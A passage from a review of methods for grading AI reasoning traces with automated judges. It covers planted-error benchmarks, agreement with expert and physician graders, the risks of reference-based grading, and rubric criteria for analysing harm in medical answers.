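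The steps that o4-mini missed had fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. It caught 93.1% of swapped numbers and 94.9% of swapped operators, but only 30 of the 37 steps (81%) with more extensive rewording. The sample is small, but the result is a worry for medicine and law, where most reasoning is in words and a judge has few symbols to check against an earlier line.

### Noticing an error and finding it

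In the second test, the judge read the whole solution and named the first step that didn't follow, or reported that all of them did.

| Judge | Damaged solutions flagged | Right step named | Sound solutions wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |

The judges flagged about nine in ten damaged solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68% of them. Some of the gap comes from near misses. When the judges flagged a damaged solution, the step they named was within two steps of the right one 76% to 81% of the time.

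Some of the other flags on damaged solutions were probably false alarms about a sound step. A judge got credit for detection if it named any step at all, and these judges also flagged 40% to 55% of the solutions with no errors. Since the judge had to name the first bad step, an early false alarm would also have kept it from reporting the real error later in the solution. All three judges tended to point too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average.

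False positives were much more common here than in the first test, partly because each step in a solution is another chance for a false alarm. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly flagging each step, it would flag 1 − 0.896¹³, or about 76%, of sound 13-step solutions. Its actual rate of 40.4% suggests that it was more lenient per step when it read the whole solution at once.

The set-up may also have caused some false alarms. In the first test, the instructions required a step to follow directly and logically from the earlier steps, with all the necessary information already present, whereas the people who labelled PRM800K only had to decide whether the step was correct and helpful. As Mittal and Arike describe these two tests, the judges received the steps but not the question, so a number taken from the question would look unsupported. A judge given the question and a reference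 analysis might do better.

### What a flag is worth

The false positive rate matters more when flawed traces are rare. Suppose o4-mini reads 1,000 traces, of which 100 are flawed, and performs as it did on whole solutions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed traces | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Sound traces | 364 | 536 | 900 |
| Total | 458 | 542 | 1,000 |

Of the 458 flags, only 94 (about one in five) are on flawed traces, and only 68 (about one in seven) also name the right step. With the rates of GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.1, about one flag in six would be right.

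In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of traces that are flawed, the share of flags that are right is

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If half the traces were flawed, 70% of o4-mini's flags would be right. Most of its flags would be false alarms for a developer whose model makes mistakes in fewer than 30% of traces. That threshold is f / (d + f), where d is the share of flawed traces that o4-mini flags and f is the share of sound traces it flags.

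The same judge is more useful for clearing traces. Of the 542 it doesn't flag, 6 are flawed, or about 1%, compared with 10% of the whole set. If people read only the flagged traces, they do a little less than half the work and miss very few errors. All of this assumes a model's own errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may not be true.

### Deleted steps

To test whether judges notice omissions, Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution. The judges gave each of the 1,800 shortened solutions a coverage score from 0 to 4, based on an overall impression rather than a count of key steps. A 4 means that all the reasoning is present, a 3 that most of it is, and a 2 that several important steps are missing.

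| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average scores stayed near 3. The judges also ranked the shortened solutions poorly. At the highest level of deletion, the rank correlation with the reference scores (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. With 10% deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 95.1% of solutions the top score, and its correlation was essentially zero.

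The result is slightly weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. In a 13-step solution, the middle region has eight steps, and deleting 70% of them removes six after rounding up. Seven of the 13 steps remain, so a judge that says "most" of the steps are there is right by count. The importance of the missing steps is what matters, and random deletion doesn't control for it. It can remove a step that any reader would fill in or one that the whole argument depends on, so the experiment doesn't measure how often judges overlook a key step in the sense used here.

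GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores using the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. When it judged the same solutions without either, its average score was 0.95 points higher at 50% deletion and 0.78 higher at 70%. This is some evidence that a judge catches more omissions when it has a reference. But with the list, GPT-4.1 didn't have to find the omissions, and being told that steps had been removed could by itself have lowered its scores. No person checked the reference scores, so the finding that judges are too generous means only that they gave higher scores than GPT-4.1 did when it had the original solution and the list.

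Mittal and Arike used only one prompt per task, and they note that better prompts might remove some of the failures. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models, so the exact rates may not hold for the best current judges.

### Contradictions, false claims and missing conditions

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) planted a wider range of errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K, with a separate prompt for each type of error, and produced 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted more than 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable.

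Three of the error types resemble the criteria for contradiction, speculation and missing steps. The rates below are averages for four proprietary models: GPT-4o, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0. o1-mini judged only a sample of the cases.

| Planted error | Meaning | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step contradiction | A step conflicts with another step | 73.6% | 16.7% |
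| Confident hallucination | A false statement made with unwarranted certainty | 63.5% | 12.1% |
| Missing condition | The reasoning goes on without a premise or condition that it needs | 35.4% | 12.9% |

The models caught contradictions about twice as often as missing conditions, which is consistent with omissions being hard to notice without a list of what should be there. Some open models did far worse. Qwen2.5-Math-72B caught 43.8% of the contradictory steps, 14.7% of the confident hallucinations and 3.3% of the steps with a missing condition, because it passed almost everything.

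People found contradictions and missing conditions closer in difficulty than the models did. Song and colleagues combine performance on wrong and sound steps into one score out of 100. Their human volunteers scored 85.0 on contradictions and 81.6 on missing conditions, while the four proprietary models averaged 68.6 and 61.6.

Missing conditions aren't always harder to catch than contradictions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, scored 71.1 on contradictions and 60.3 on missing conditions in mathematics. On a companion set of physics problems, it scored 71.1 on contradictions and 72.9 on missing conditions, and the results for chemistry were similar. Which type is harder may depend on the subject, or on how obvious GPT-4o made the planted errors.

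The planted flaws also match the three criteria only loosely. A confident hallucination is false, but speculation, such as the arthritis claim in the warfarin example, may be true. A judge can't catch that claim by knowing more medicine, so the 63.5% is weak evidence of how well it would apply a speculation criterion. In the missing-condition cases, the omission makes later steps wrong, and the judge can find those errors in the text. An omission that leaves every step correct, as in the warfarin trace without the bleeding risk, is probably harder to spot.

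Some of the labels are debatable too. In one published example, the solution needs the product of two sines, and GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for their sum. Song and colleagues label eight steps as wrong, but three of these only state the formula and apply it correctly. Those three steps don't help solve the problem, but they are true, and a judge that accepts them loses marks. A version of Gemini 2.0 accepted two of them. It also accepted the next two steps, which are false, so the debatable labels don't explain all of its errors. The trace ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x", which could alert an attentive judge that someone had planted an error.

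### A reference trace with damaged copies

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceLift-Groups, a dataset that pairs each reference trace with several damaged copies. It covers 6,000 problems, half in school mathematics and half in programming, with seven types of flaw in each subject. The mathematical flaws include arithmetic slips, confused units, dropped cases and conclusions reached without the intermediate steps.

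For mathematics, the model that planted the flaws was told to keep most of the original wording, carry the error through any later calculations so that the trace stayed consistent, and never mention that anything was wrong. A judge therefore can't rely on giveaways like a remark about the mistake.

Han and colleagues used the dataset to train a grader that scores a trace without seeing the reference or the final answer. On 299 mathematics problems held out from training, the grader gave the reference trace a higher score than the damaged copy in 99.15% of 1,887 comparisons. The rate was lowest for arithmetic slips, at 97.79%, and was 98.46% for dropped cases.

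This task was easier than the one the other judges faced, so the far better rates aren't directly comparable. A grader can rank two traces correctly without a threshold for what is acceptable, which a judge needs when it sees only one trace. The problems were also simpler, and the grader had trained on the same seven types of flaw, produced by the same process. Han and colleagues say the result doesn't show broad generalisation beyond data built this way. Every damaged mathematics trace had to lead to a different answer, so a grader that could solve the problem might have rejected the trace for its answer alone.

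A general-purpose model did much worse at telling traces apart. Han and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without the special training, use the same rubric to score 600 programming traces that another model produced during its own training. Qwen gave 573 of them full marks. Nobody had planted flaws in these traces, so it isn't clear how many deserved full marks, but scores this uniform can't separate better traces from worse ones.

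TraceLift-Groups would suit a direct test of reference-based judging because every damaged trace comes with its reference. A researcher could give a judge both and count how many flaws it found. Han and colleagues did something similar when annotating the data, but they gave the judge the correct final answer instead of the reference trace. Its average scores for the damaged mathematics traces ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 out of 1, depending on the type of flaw. These scores clearly separate the damaged traces from a good one, but the judge could have produced them by comparing final answers.

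### From planted flaws to natural errors

A planted flaw often contradicts the steps that follow it. Suppose a sound solution has the steps 12 × 4 = 48 and 48 + 5 = 53. If someone changes only the first step to 12 × 4 = 46, the next step still starts from 48, and a judge can see the mismatch without multiplying. A model that makes the same mistake on its own will usually carry on from 46 and get 51. The two steps then agree, and the judge has to check the multiplication. Mittal and Arike changed one step and left the rest alone, so their whole-solution test may make judges look better at finding errors than they are. The mathematics traces in TraceLift-Groups are closer to natural mistakes in this respect.

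An overall detection rate also depends partly on which flaws the researchers chose to plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* acknowledges that its planted errors may not occur in the same proportions as natural ones. Based on the PRMBench averages, the proprietary models would catch about 66% of wrong steps if four in five were contradictions and the rest came from missing conditions, but 43% if the proportions were reversed.

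Planted errors may not be good substitutes for natural ones, even when they take the same form. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected multiplication mistakes from three small models and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each model. The artificial errors included between 95.3% and 99.0% of the models' own mistakes, but training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves. The experiment was about training, not judging, but it is a reason to be careful about treating planted and natural errors as interchangeable.

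Detection also depends on the judge's task. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested peer-review systems on 115 scientific papers, each with one planted error. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. Sometimes it had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. The judges in the mathematics tests read short texts and were told to look for a bad step. A judge applying a dozen criteria to a long trace may be more like the peer-review systems.

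The false positive rates from Mittal and Arike probably carry over better than their detection rates, because the sound solutions were unaltered model output. But those solutions were short and mathematical, and longer traces with abandoned ideas and corrections could produce more false alarms. Comparisons between judges are also useful when they all read the same traces, since any oddities in the planted flaws affect every judge.

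If a judge misses a deliberate and fairly obvious omission, developers have little reason to trust it with subtler ones. A catch is harder to interpret, because the judge may have noticed where the edited text meets the original, the changed answer, or some pattern typical of the model that planted the flaw. To find out how many natural errors a judge catches, researchers need unaltered traces that experts have graded.

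## Comparisons with expert graders

Researchers have experts and an automated judge separately grade the same unaltered traces, then compare the grades. The errors in these traces are ones that models really make, but nobody knows the correct verdicts for certain, only what the experts thought. It is better to compare grades trace by trace or step by step than to compare averages, because a judge that is too harsh on some traces and too lenient on others can still match the experts' average score.

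### Checking each expert step against the trace

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten public medical datasets. Two physicians separately broke down the reasoning for each question into steps, and a third made the final version if they disagreed. For each expert step, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the whole trace and that step, and decides whether the trace supports it. The trace's score is its coverage, the share of expert steps it supports. The judge looks for each step anywhere in the trace, so the model can make the points in any order and divide them up in any way.

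In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a 62-year-old man develops a fever and a cough a week after entering hospital with a stroke, and the task is to identify the microbe that likely caused them. The experts reason in three steps: his temperature and blood count suggest a bacterial infection, he probably has hospital-acquired pneumonia, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like him. The model's trace contains the first two steps, but the model chooses a different bacterium, so the trace scores 2/3 despite the wrong answer. The model also describes his white-cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although the normal adult range extends to about 11,000. A coverage score can't reflect that mistake, because it counts only the reference steps that appear in the trace.

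Zhou and colleagues graded traces from twelve models and compared three automated methods with expert graders. The text-similarity measures score a trace by how closely its words or their meanings match the reference.

| Method | Correlation with experts' scores | Match with experts' ranking of the models | Average scores given to the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.77 |
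| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 | varies by measure |

The experts' own averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Without the expert steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps the question needed and count how many the trace contained. It gave every model a high score, much as the judges gave overly high coverage scores to solutions with deleted steps. Text similarity did poorly partly because models tend to repeat the wording of the case, so even a weak trace resembles the reference.

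The gap between the first two rows is large, but the expert steps may not account for all of it. Zhou and colleagues say in one place that the experts decided for themselves which steps a question needed, and in another that they checked the trace for the steps already in the reference. If the second description is right, some of the agreement between the experts and the better judge comes from using the same list of steps, while the other judge had to write its own. The ten people who annotated the questions also took part in the grading. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a stronger judge might need the reference less.

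Zhou and colleagues also report precision and recall, counting a step as positive when the trace contains it. Precision averaged 0.849 and recall 0.839. Suppose these figures apply to single steps, and the experts find 60 of 100 reference steps in a set of traces. The judge would credit about 59 steps, including 50 that the experts found. It would overlook 9 of the 40 omissions and wrongly report 10 steps as missing, so 19 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong even though its total is almost right. The total is good enough for ranking models, but a developer who wants to know what a particular trace left out would need to check the verdicts.

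In one of the published errors, the judge credited a line of reasoning that was later rejected in the trace. In another, it reported key information as missing when the experts thought the trace contained the essentials. Clearer instructions about withdrawn claims and equivalent wording might prevent some of these errors, but a weak judge may not follow them. When scoring one model's traces against the same expert steps, the larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave averages of 0.70 to 0.89.

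The judge's main advantage is cost. Expert grading took about 62 hours, compared with 52 minutes and 80 cents for GPT-4o-mini.

### Accurate traces with missing steps

MedR-Bench grades more than coverage. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built it from 1,453 published case reports. GPT-4o reorganised each report into a description of the patient, a reasoning reference taken from the authors' discussion, and the diagnosis or treatment. A second system, also based on GPT-4o, then computes three figures for a trace:

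- Efficiency is the share of the trace's steps that add something towards the decision. Steps that restate the case, repeat an earlier conclusion or have no bearing on the decision don't count.
- Factuality is the share of those useful steps that are correct. The system searches the web for each step and compares the step with what it finds.
- Completeness is the share of the reference steps that appear in the trace, which is coverage again.

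When models had all the test results and only had to make the diagnosis, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest factuality, at 98.2%, and the highest completeness, at 83.3%, which means it left out about one reference step in six. Qiu and colleagues put completeness at 70% to 80% for the models in general, while factuality was mostly above 90%. Alibaba's QwQ, which writes at length, had the highest completeness of the open models, at 80.0%, even though only 71.2% of its steps were useful and 84.0% of those were correct.

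This is some of the clearest evidence for a separate criterion on missing steps, since most of these traces would have received nearly full marks under a rubric that covered only accuracy. It is less clear how serious the omissions were. Qiu and colleagues treat every step in a case report as essential, but case report authors write with hindsight, often to teach something, and a doctor could reach the same diagnosis without everything in their discussion.

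Four people tested the system by checking 100 cases for each of its three kinds of decision. They accepted 98% of its decisions on usefulness and 99% on factuality, but only 90% on completeness. If all the errors on completeness went in one direction, a measured score of 75% could mean a true score anywhere from 65% to 85%. The checkers were also reviewing the system's verdicts rather than grading from scratch, and it is easier to agree with an existing verdict, so these rates may overstate the system's accuracy.

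### Showing the judge one step at a time

A judge who knows how a trace ends may grade its earlier steps too kindly or too harshly. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* with causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE). The judge receives only the question, the steps so far and the step to be graded, without any later steps or a reference analysis.

Do and colleagues took 100 model-written solutions to school mathematics problems and 100 to competition problems, half of them containing an error. Three specialists in mathematics education labelled every step in each set for relevance (does it address a necessary part of the question?) and coherence (does it follow from the steps before?). Labels for correctness came from earlier datasets. Seven language models then judged the steps, once with CaSE and once with the whole trace in view. These are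 the average rates at which the seven judges matched the human labels, calculated from the published results:

| Criterion | School problems: whole trace | School problems: CaSE | Competition problems: whole trace | Competition problems: CaSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 87.3% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Coherence | 88.0% | 88.4% | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| Correctness | 70.9% | 90.7% | 73.5% | 90.7% |

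Nearly all the improvement is in correctness. On relevance and coherence, the two qualities Do and colleagues set out to measure, CaSE raised agreement by less than 2.5 percentage points on average, and some judges did slightly worse with it. GPT-4o's agreement on coherence, for example, fell from 91.2% to 90.3% on the school problems.

Raw agreement also overstates the gain in correctness, because most steps are sound. Macro-F1 corrects for this by computing F1 separately for sound and flawed steps and averaging the two. By that measure, the gain is about 10 points on the school problems and 8 on the competition problems. This is still a real improvement, and it requires little beyond more calls to the judge.

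The method suits some criteria better than others. A judge that sees only the steps so far can't report that a trace never mentions bleeding, because a later step might mention it. It also can't know whether the model will later withdraw a claim. A rubric that checks for missing steps or for contradictions that remain at the end would therefore need a second pass over the whole trace.

### Grading open-ended reasoning without a reference

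Many questions have no expert reference. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge works without one in medicine, where the reasoning is less like a proof. A small model recommended the next step for 40 real paediatric urology cases and explained its reasons. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of its explanations as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partly true. Kohli and colleagues counted all but the correct segments as flawed.

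The study tested direct judges, which decide whether each segment of a trace is trustworthy, and an audit of the trace's structure. In the audit, a language model only answers small questions about whether certain earlier segments support a later one. A program then works backwards from each segment and accepts it if it finds a set of supporting segments that all trace back, in the same way, to the description of the case. If a segment in the set has no support of its own, the program tries another set.

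| Method | Flawed segments caught | Sound segments wrongly flagged | Difference | Balanced F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 40.7% | 10.0% | 30.7 points | 0.560 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 43.4% | 18.1% | 25.3 points | 0.568 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct | 28.3% | 6.9% | 21.4 points | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 4.1% | 4.4% | −0.3 points | 0.079 |
| Audit with GPT-OSS-120B | 64.1% | 47.5% | 16.6 points | 0.577 |
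| Audit with Qwen3-30B | 51.0% | 40.6% | 10.4 points | 0.549 |

The direct judges missed more than half of the flawed segments, and Qwen3-30B missed nearly all of them. The same judges generally caught more on olympiad mathematics. Kohli and colleagues conclude that direct judges accept fluent medical prose too readily, and the figures support that. But some of the misses may reflect a disagreement about standards. A segment that says a diagnosis is possible but uncertain could count as flawed here, even though it would pass under a sensible criterion for speculation.

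The case for the audit is weaker. Kohli and colleagues rely on balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flawed segments caught and the share of sound ones accepted. This measure favors judges that do about equally well on both. A coin toss scores 0.50, and the audit scores only slightly higher, at 0.55 to 0.58, while flagging 41% to 48% of the sound segments. If we instead subtract the share of sound segments flagged from the share of flawed ones caught, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does better without the audit. The audit does improve Qwen3-30B, a weaker judge.

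It also checks only whether a trace supports its own claims, as Kohli and colleagues make clear. A false premise can pass if later steps follow from it. A true statement of general medicine, such as that warfarin slows clotting, may lack support earlier in the trace, which could explain many of the false alarms.

One of their cases suggests what a reference would add. The patient had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The model recommended reassurance and no further imaging, but the physician wanted an assessment of the patient's urine stream, follow-up imaging and possibly surgery on the opening. A reference could have listed those points for the judge. But nobody tested the same judges with a reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem one would solve.

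### How often experts agree with each other

All these comparisons treat the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts often disagree, even about whether a single response meets a single criterion. The largest source of evidence is HealthBench, for which physicians gave 60,896 grades on 34 criteria shared across its conversations. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

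Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) found almost the same rate of agreement in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan. Two physicians independently decided whether a response met each criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria as written, so physicians can evidently accept a criterion and still differ about what meets it.

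This limits what a judge's agreement with a physician can show. Suppose that every verdict has a right answer and that each physician gives it with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.756

which gives a ≈ 0.86. A perfect judge would then agree with either physician only 86% of the time. A judge that reached 76% would agree with a physician as often as a second physician does, and one that reached 95% would probably have picked up that physician's habits along with the medicine. Comparing the judge with a majority of three such physicians would raise the ceiling to about 95%.

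The calculation is too simple for medicine, because physicians trained in the same way may make the same mistakes, and some criteria are vague enough that neither verdict is wrong. Still, a judge's rate of agreement with experts means little unless it is reported with the experts' rate of agreement with each other on the same material.

GPT-4.1, the judge that OpenAI used for HealthBench, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 on a sample of the same data. The two Japanese physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The responses and criteria differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the judge was not far behind a second physician. These grades are all for finished responses, and agreement on reasoning traces could well be lower because traces are longer and include ideas that the model abandons.

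### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

The main objection to reference-based grading is that the reference may contain a mistake or describe only one of several sound approaches. In both cases the judge marks down good reasoning, and a judge that follows the reference more closely does so more reliably. Do and colleagues give this as a reason for grading without a reference.

Having experts write the reference reduces the risk of mistakes but doesn't remove it. In the pneumonia example, the experts' first step cites the normal white-cell count as part of the evidence for a bacterial infection. Their third step concerns early-onset pneumonia, a term doctors usually reserve for cases that begin in the first four days of a hospital stay, but this man fell ill after a week. The experts' answer may still be right, but a trace that correctly called the pneumonia late-onset could lose a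 mark. References written by models carry a further risk. Zhou and colleagues avoided them because nobody had established how well they match expert judgment, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have introduced errors when it rewrote the case reports.

Narrowness may be the more common problem. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 criteria written or reviewed by physicians. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Some answers may have been hurried or poor, and Zheng and colleagues had already dropped cases on which language models scored above 50%, which probably left the more demanding lists. But if practising doctors omit two-thirds of a list, a good answer can probably do without many of its items. Zheng and colleagues responded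 by giving no credit below 10 criteria and increasing credit above that. This makes the standard more realistic, but all the criteria count equally, so a response could pass by meeting ten minor criteria and omit the most important one.

One reply to the objection is to accept equivalent routes, as a good rule for key steps already does. MedThink-Bench's method partly does this by ignoring order and wording, but it can't credit a different argument because the judge still checks for each of the experts' steps. The high correlation with expert scores would be evidence that this limitation seldom matters if the experts had decided for themselves which steps were necessary. If they graded from the reference list, they and the judge would have marked down the same unconventional traces, and the correlation would not reveal the problem.

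Another option is to keep several references and score the trace against the closest one, as MME-CoT does. This helps only if one of them takes the same approach as the model. MedThink-Bench could have collected such alternatives, because two physicians worked on every question separately. When they disagreed, a third physician's decision left a single reference. That makes sense if one of the two was mistaken, but it discards useful information if both were right.

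The evidence is strongest for having experts review the criteria and the disputed verdicts. HealthBench's criteria sometimes assume the medicines and services of another country. A response that gives Japan's ambulance number, 119, would lose points under a criterion that expects a foreign one. Hisada and colleagues had a language model draft Japanese versions, a specialist revise them and two more physicians review the result. A group that included physicians then settled the remaining disagreements about the criteria and about whether responses met them.

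They graded 18 models with the adapted criteria and with a plain translation. On the criteria that differed, 17.7% of verdicts changed, while repeating the grading changed 7.3%. The adaptation also reduced false penalties by 7.1 percentage points on criteria that describe faults and needed changing for Japan. The ranking of the models stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.82), so a developer who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed the bad criteria.

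This shows that expert review can correct criteria that penalise sound advice, although the evidence again covers only finished responses and a fairly obvious kind of mismatch. It doesn't show that the physicians' final decisions were right where they had disagreed. Experts also don't have to review every trace. A judge that works from a reference could send them only the traces it marks down for departing from the reference, along with a sample of those it passes.

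Developers can also limit the harm from a wrong or narrow reference by using it for fewer judgments. In MedR-Bench, such a reference affects completeness but not factuality, because the system checks each claim against outside sources. A trace therefore isn't penalized for a true point that the reference omits, and low completeness with high factuality can mean that the trace used different but sound reasoning.

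## Harm analysis: the criterion, and audits of real reasoning traces

A rubric item called "harm" or "safety" can ask at least three different questions. The trace about the man on warfarin contained the claim that a couple of ibuprofen tablets would not affect his risk of bleeding, and the answer to each question is different for it:

| Question | In the warfarin trace |
| --- | --- |
| Does the trace analyse possible harm? | Partly. It names the risk of serious bleeding and advises against ibuprofen. |
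| How much harm could a flaw in the trace cause? | A lot. If he believes the reassurance, he could take the tablets and bleed. |
| Does the trace itself contain harmful content? | Nothing that would help anyone hurt someone, although a judge might count the reassurance as medical misinformation. |

A model's reasoning can do well on one question and badly on another. A model asked to help with a crime may analyse the danger thoroughly but write down details a criminal could use in the process. A model that misplaces a decimal point in a drug dose writes nothing that looks harmful, but the mistake could kill someone. If a judge gives a single score for all of this, readers can't tell which problem a low score reflects.

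### A criterion that a stock warning can't meet

Many traces contain a line such as "this may carry risks, so consult a professional". A judge looking for "a discussion of safety" would probably accept it. To rule it out, the criterion has to break harm analysis into parts that a stock warning lacks:

| Part | The trace must say | Not enough | Enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | who is at risk, and what puts them at risk | "Some people should avoid this medicine." | "He takes warfarin, so ibuprofen is riskier for him than for most people." |
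| Route | what action or omission could lead to what injury | "There may be side effects." | "Taking ibuprofen as well could make him bleed, for example in the stomach." |
| Severity | how bad it could be | "This could be a problem." | "The bleeding could put him in hospital or kill him." |
| Consequence | what the risk changes in the answer | "He should consult a doctor." | "The answer should steer him to paracetamol and tell him to get urgent help if his stools turn black." |

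The four sentences in the third column would fit a question about hay fever tablets just as well. The judge gives no credit for a warning that could be moved unchanged to another patient with another question. Advice to see a doctor can still get credit when it is tied to the case, as in "he should ask a pharmacist before the first tablet, because of the warfarin". Jiang and colleagues have a similar rule for emergencies in the King's College London rubric. A response that lists several places a patient could go for help gets no credit unless it gets the urgency and the level of care right.

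The warfarin trace meets the first three parts. It includes the fact that he takes warfarin and that adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. It doesn't explain that ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining, but the "route" part only needs the link from tablet to injury, and the stomach lining is already a key step with its own weight.

The trace fails the last part. It advises him not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees, but it never retracts the claim that a couple of tablets would make no difference. A man with a sore knee could reasonably conclude that two tablets are fine. The "consequence" criterion must therefore also require that no unretracted claim in the trace undoes the advice. The judge should link this failure to the contradiction already recorded for that claim.

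A score of three out of four would be too high for this trace, because recognising a danger is of little use if the advice doesn't account for it. A developer who wants a single verdict can require all four parts.

The criterion should also let a trace pass when there is little risk, because otherwise the easiest way to satisfy it is to invent a danger. If the man had asked whether he could put an ice pack on his knee, a good trace might contain only a brief note that ice can hurt bare skin and a suggestion to use a cloth. The wording should therefore accept a statement that serious harm is unlikely, provided it comes with a reason specific to the case.

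*MoReBench* (2025) covers cases where every option hurts somebody, with 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what experts think the reasoning should include or avoid. The criteria cover identifying the moral considerations, weighing the trade-offs and giving a recommendation that someone can act on. With about 23 criteria per scenario, a trace can't score well just by noting that the situation is ethically complex. But experts can agree that a trace should weigh a duty to a patient against a duty to the patient's family without agreeing on which should take priority, so criteria about what the reasoning considers are easier to defend than criteria about its conclusion.

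### A safety flag that good scores can't cancel

Suppose a response tells the man to take ibuprofen. Under the King's College London rubric, it might get a 1 for factual accuracy and a 1 for clinical safety, but a 5 in each of the other four domains that apply. The mean is 22/6, or about 3.7. A response that contains no dangerous advice and gets four 4s and two 3s has the same mean.

Jiang and colleagues deal with this by reporting a safety flag separately from the scores. An assessor raises the flag if the response does any of these:

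- recommends something the patient's condition or medicines rule out;
- omits an essential safety action;
- recommends urgent care only after a delay that matters in that case.

The assessor also records which requirement the response broke and the words that broke it. The flag stands whatever the response scores elsewhere. A score of 1 or 2 for recognising emergencies or avoiding harm prompts the assessor to recheck the response against the list of safety requirements, but they raise the flag only if the response broke one.

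The case authors write the list before anyone reads a response, because an assessor who has just read a fluent answer may decide that whatever it left out was optional. An assessor can just as easily treat almost any useful caveat as essential after noticing that it is missing. The case authors therefore have to separate mandatory requirements from helpful extras in advance, and name the alternatives they would accept.

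For the warfarin question, the list might read:

- **Hazard:** serious bleeding from ibuprofen taken with warfarin.
- **Unacceptable action:** telling him that he can take ibuprofen, in any amount, without a doctor's agreement.
- **Essential action:** telling him that the combination can cause serious bleeding.
- **Acceptable alternatives:** paracetamol, or asking a pharmacist or doctor before taking any painkiller.
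- **Time limit:** urgent help at once if he already has signs of bleeding.

The claim about a couple of tablets raises the flag because the criterion includes the words "in any amount". Without them, a judge could decide not to raise it because the trace advises against ibuprofen overall. If the claim appears only in the trace and the man sees only the answer, he never reads the false reassurance. When a rubric covers both the trace and the answer, the judge should record a separate flag for each.

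Because nothing can cancel a flag, the judge's mistakes matter more. If a case has three mandatory requirements and a judge wrongly reports a breach of each 5% of the time, independently, it will flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of safe responses. That is a good reason to have a person confirm each flag. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety, because it means only that the assessor found none of the listed errors. The flag still needs testing, like the rest of their rubric.

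### How much harm a flaw could cause

Ranking flaws by severity requires estimating what would happen if a patient or doctor acted on them. One way is to calculate severity by rule, as *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for planted errors in medical reasoning. Its test set has 6,500 questions, each with a sound trace and a damaged one, and 86 physicians helped check the material. The 14 types of error include missed safety checks, invented findings and ignored patient details. In one trace, the model that planted the error invented a blood test result and relied on it in later steps, but the trace still ended with the correct diagnosis.

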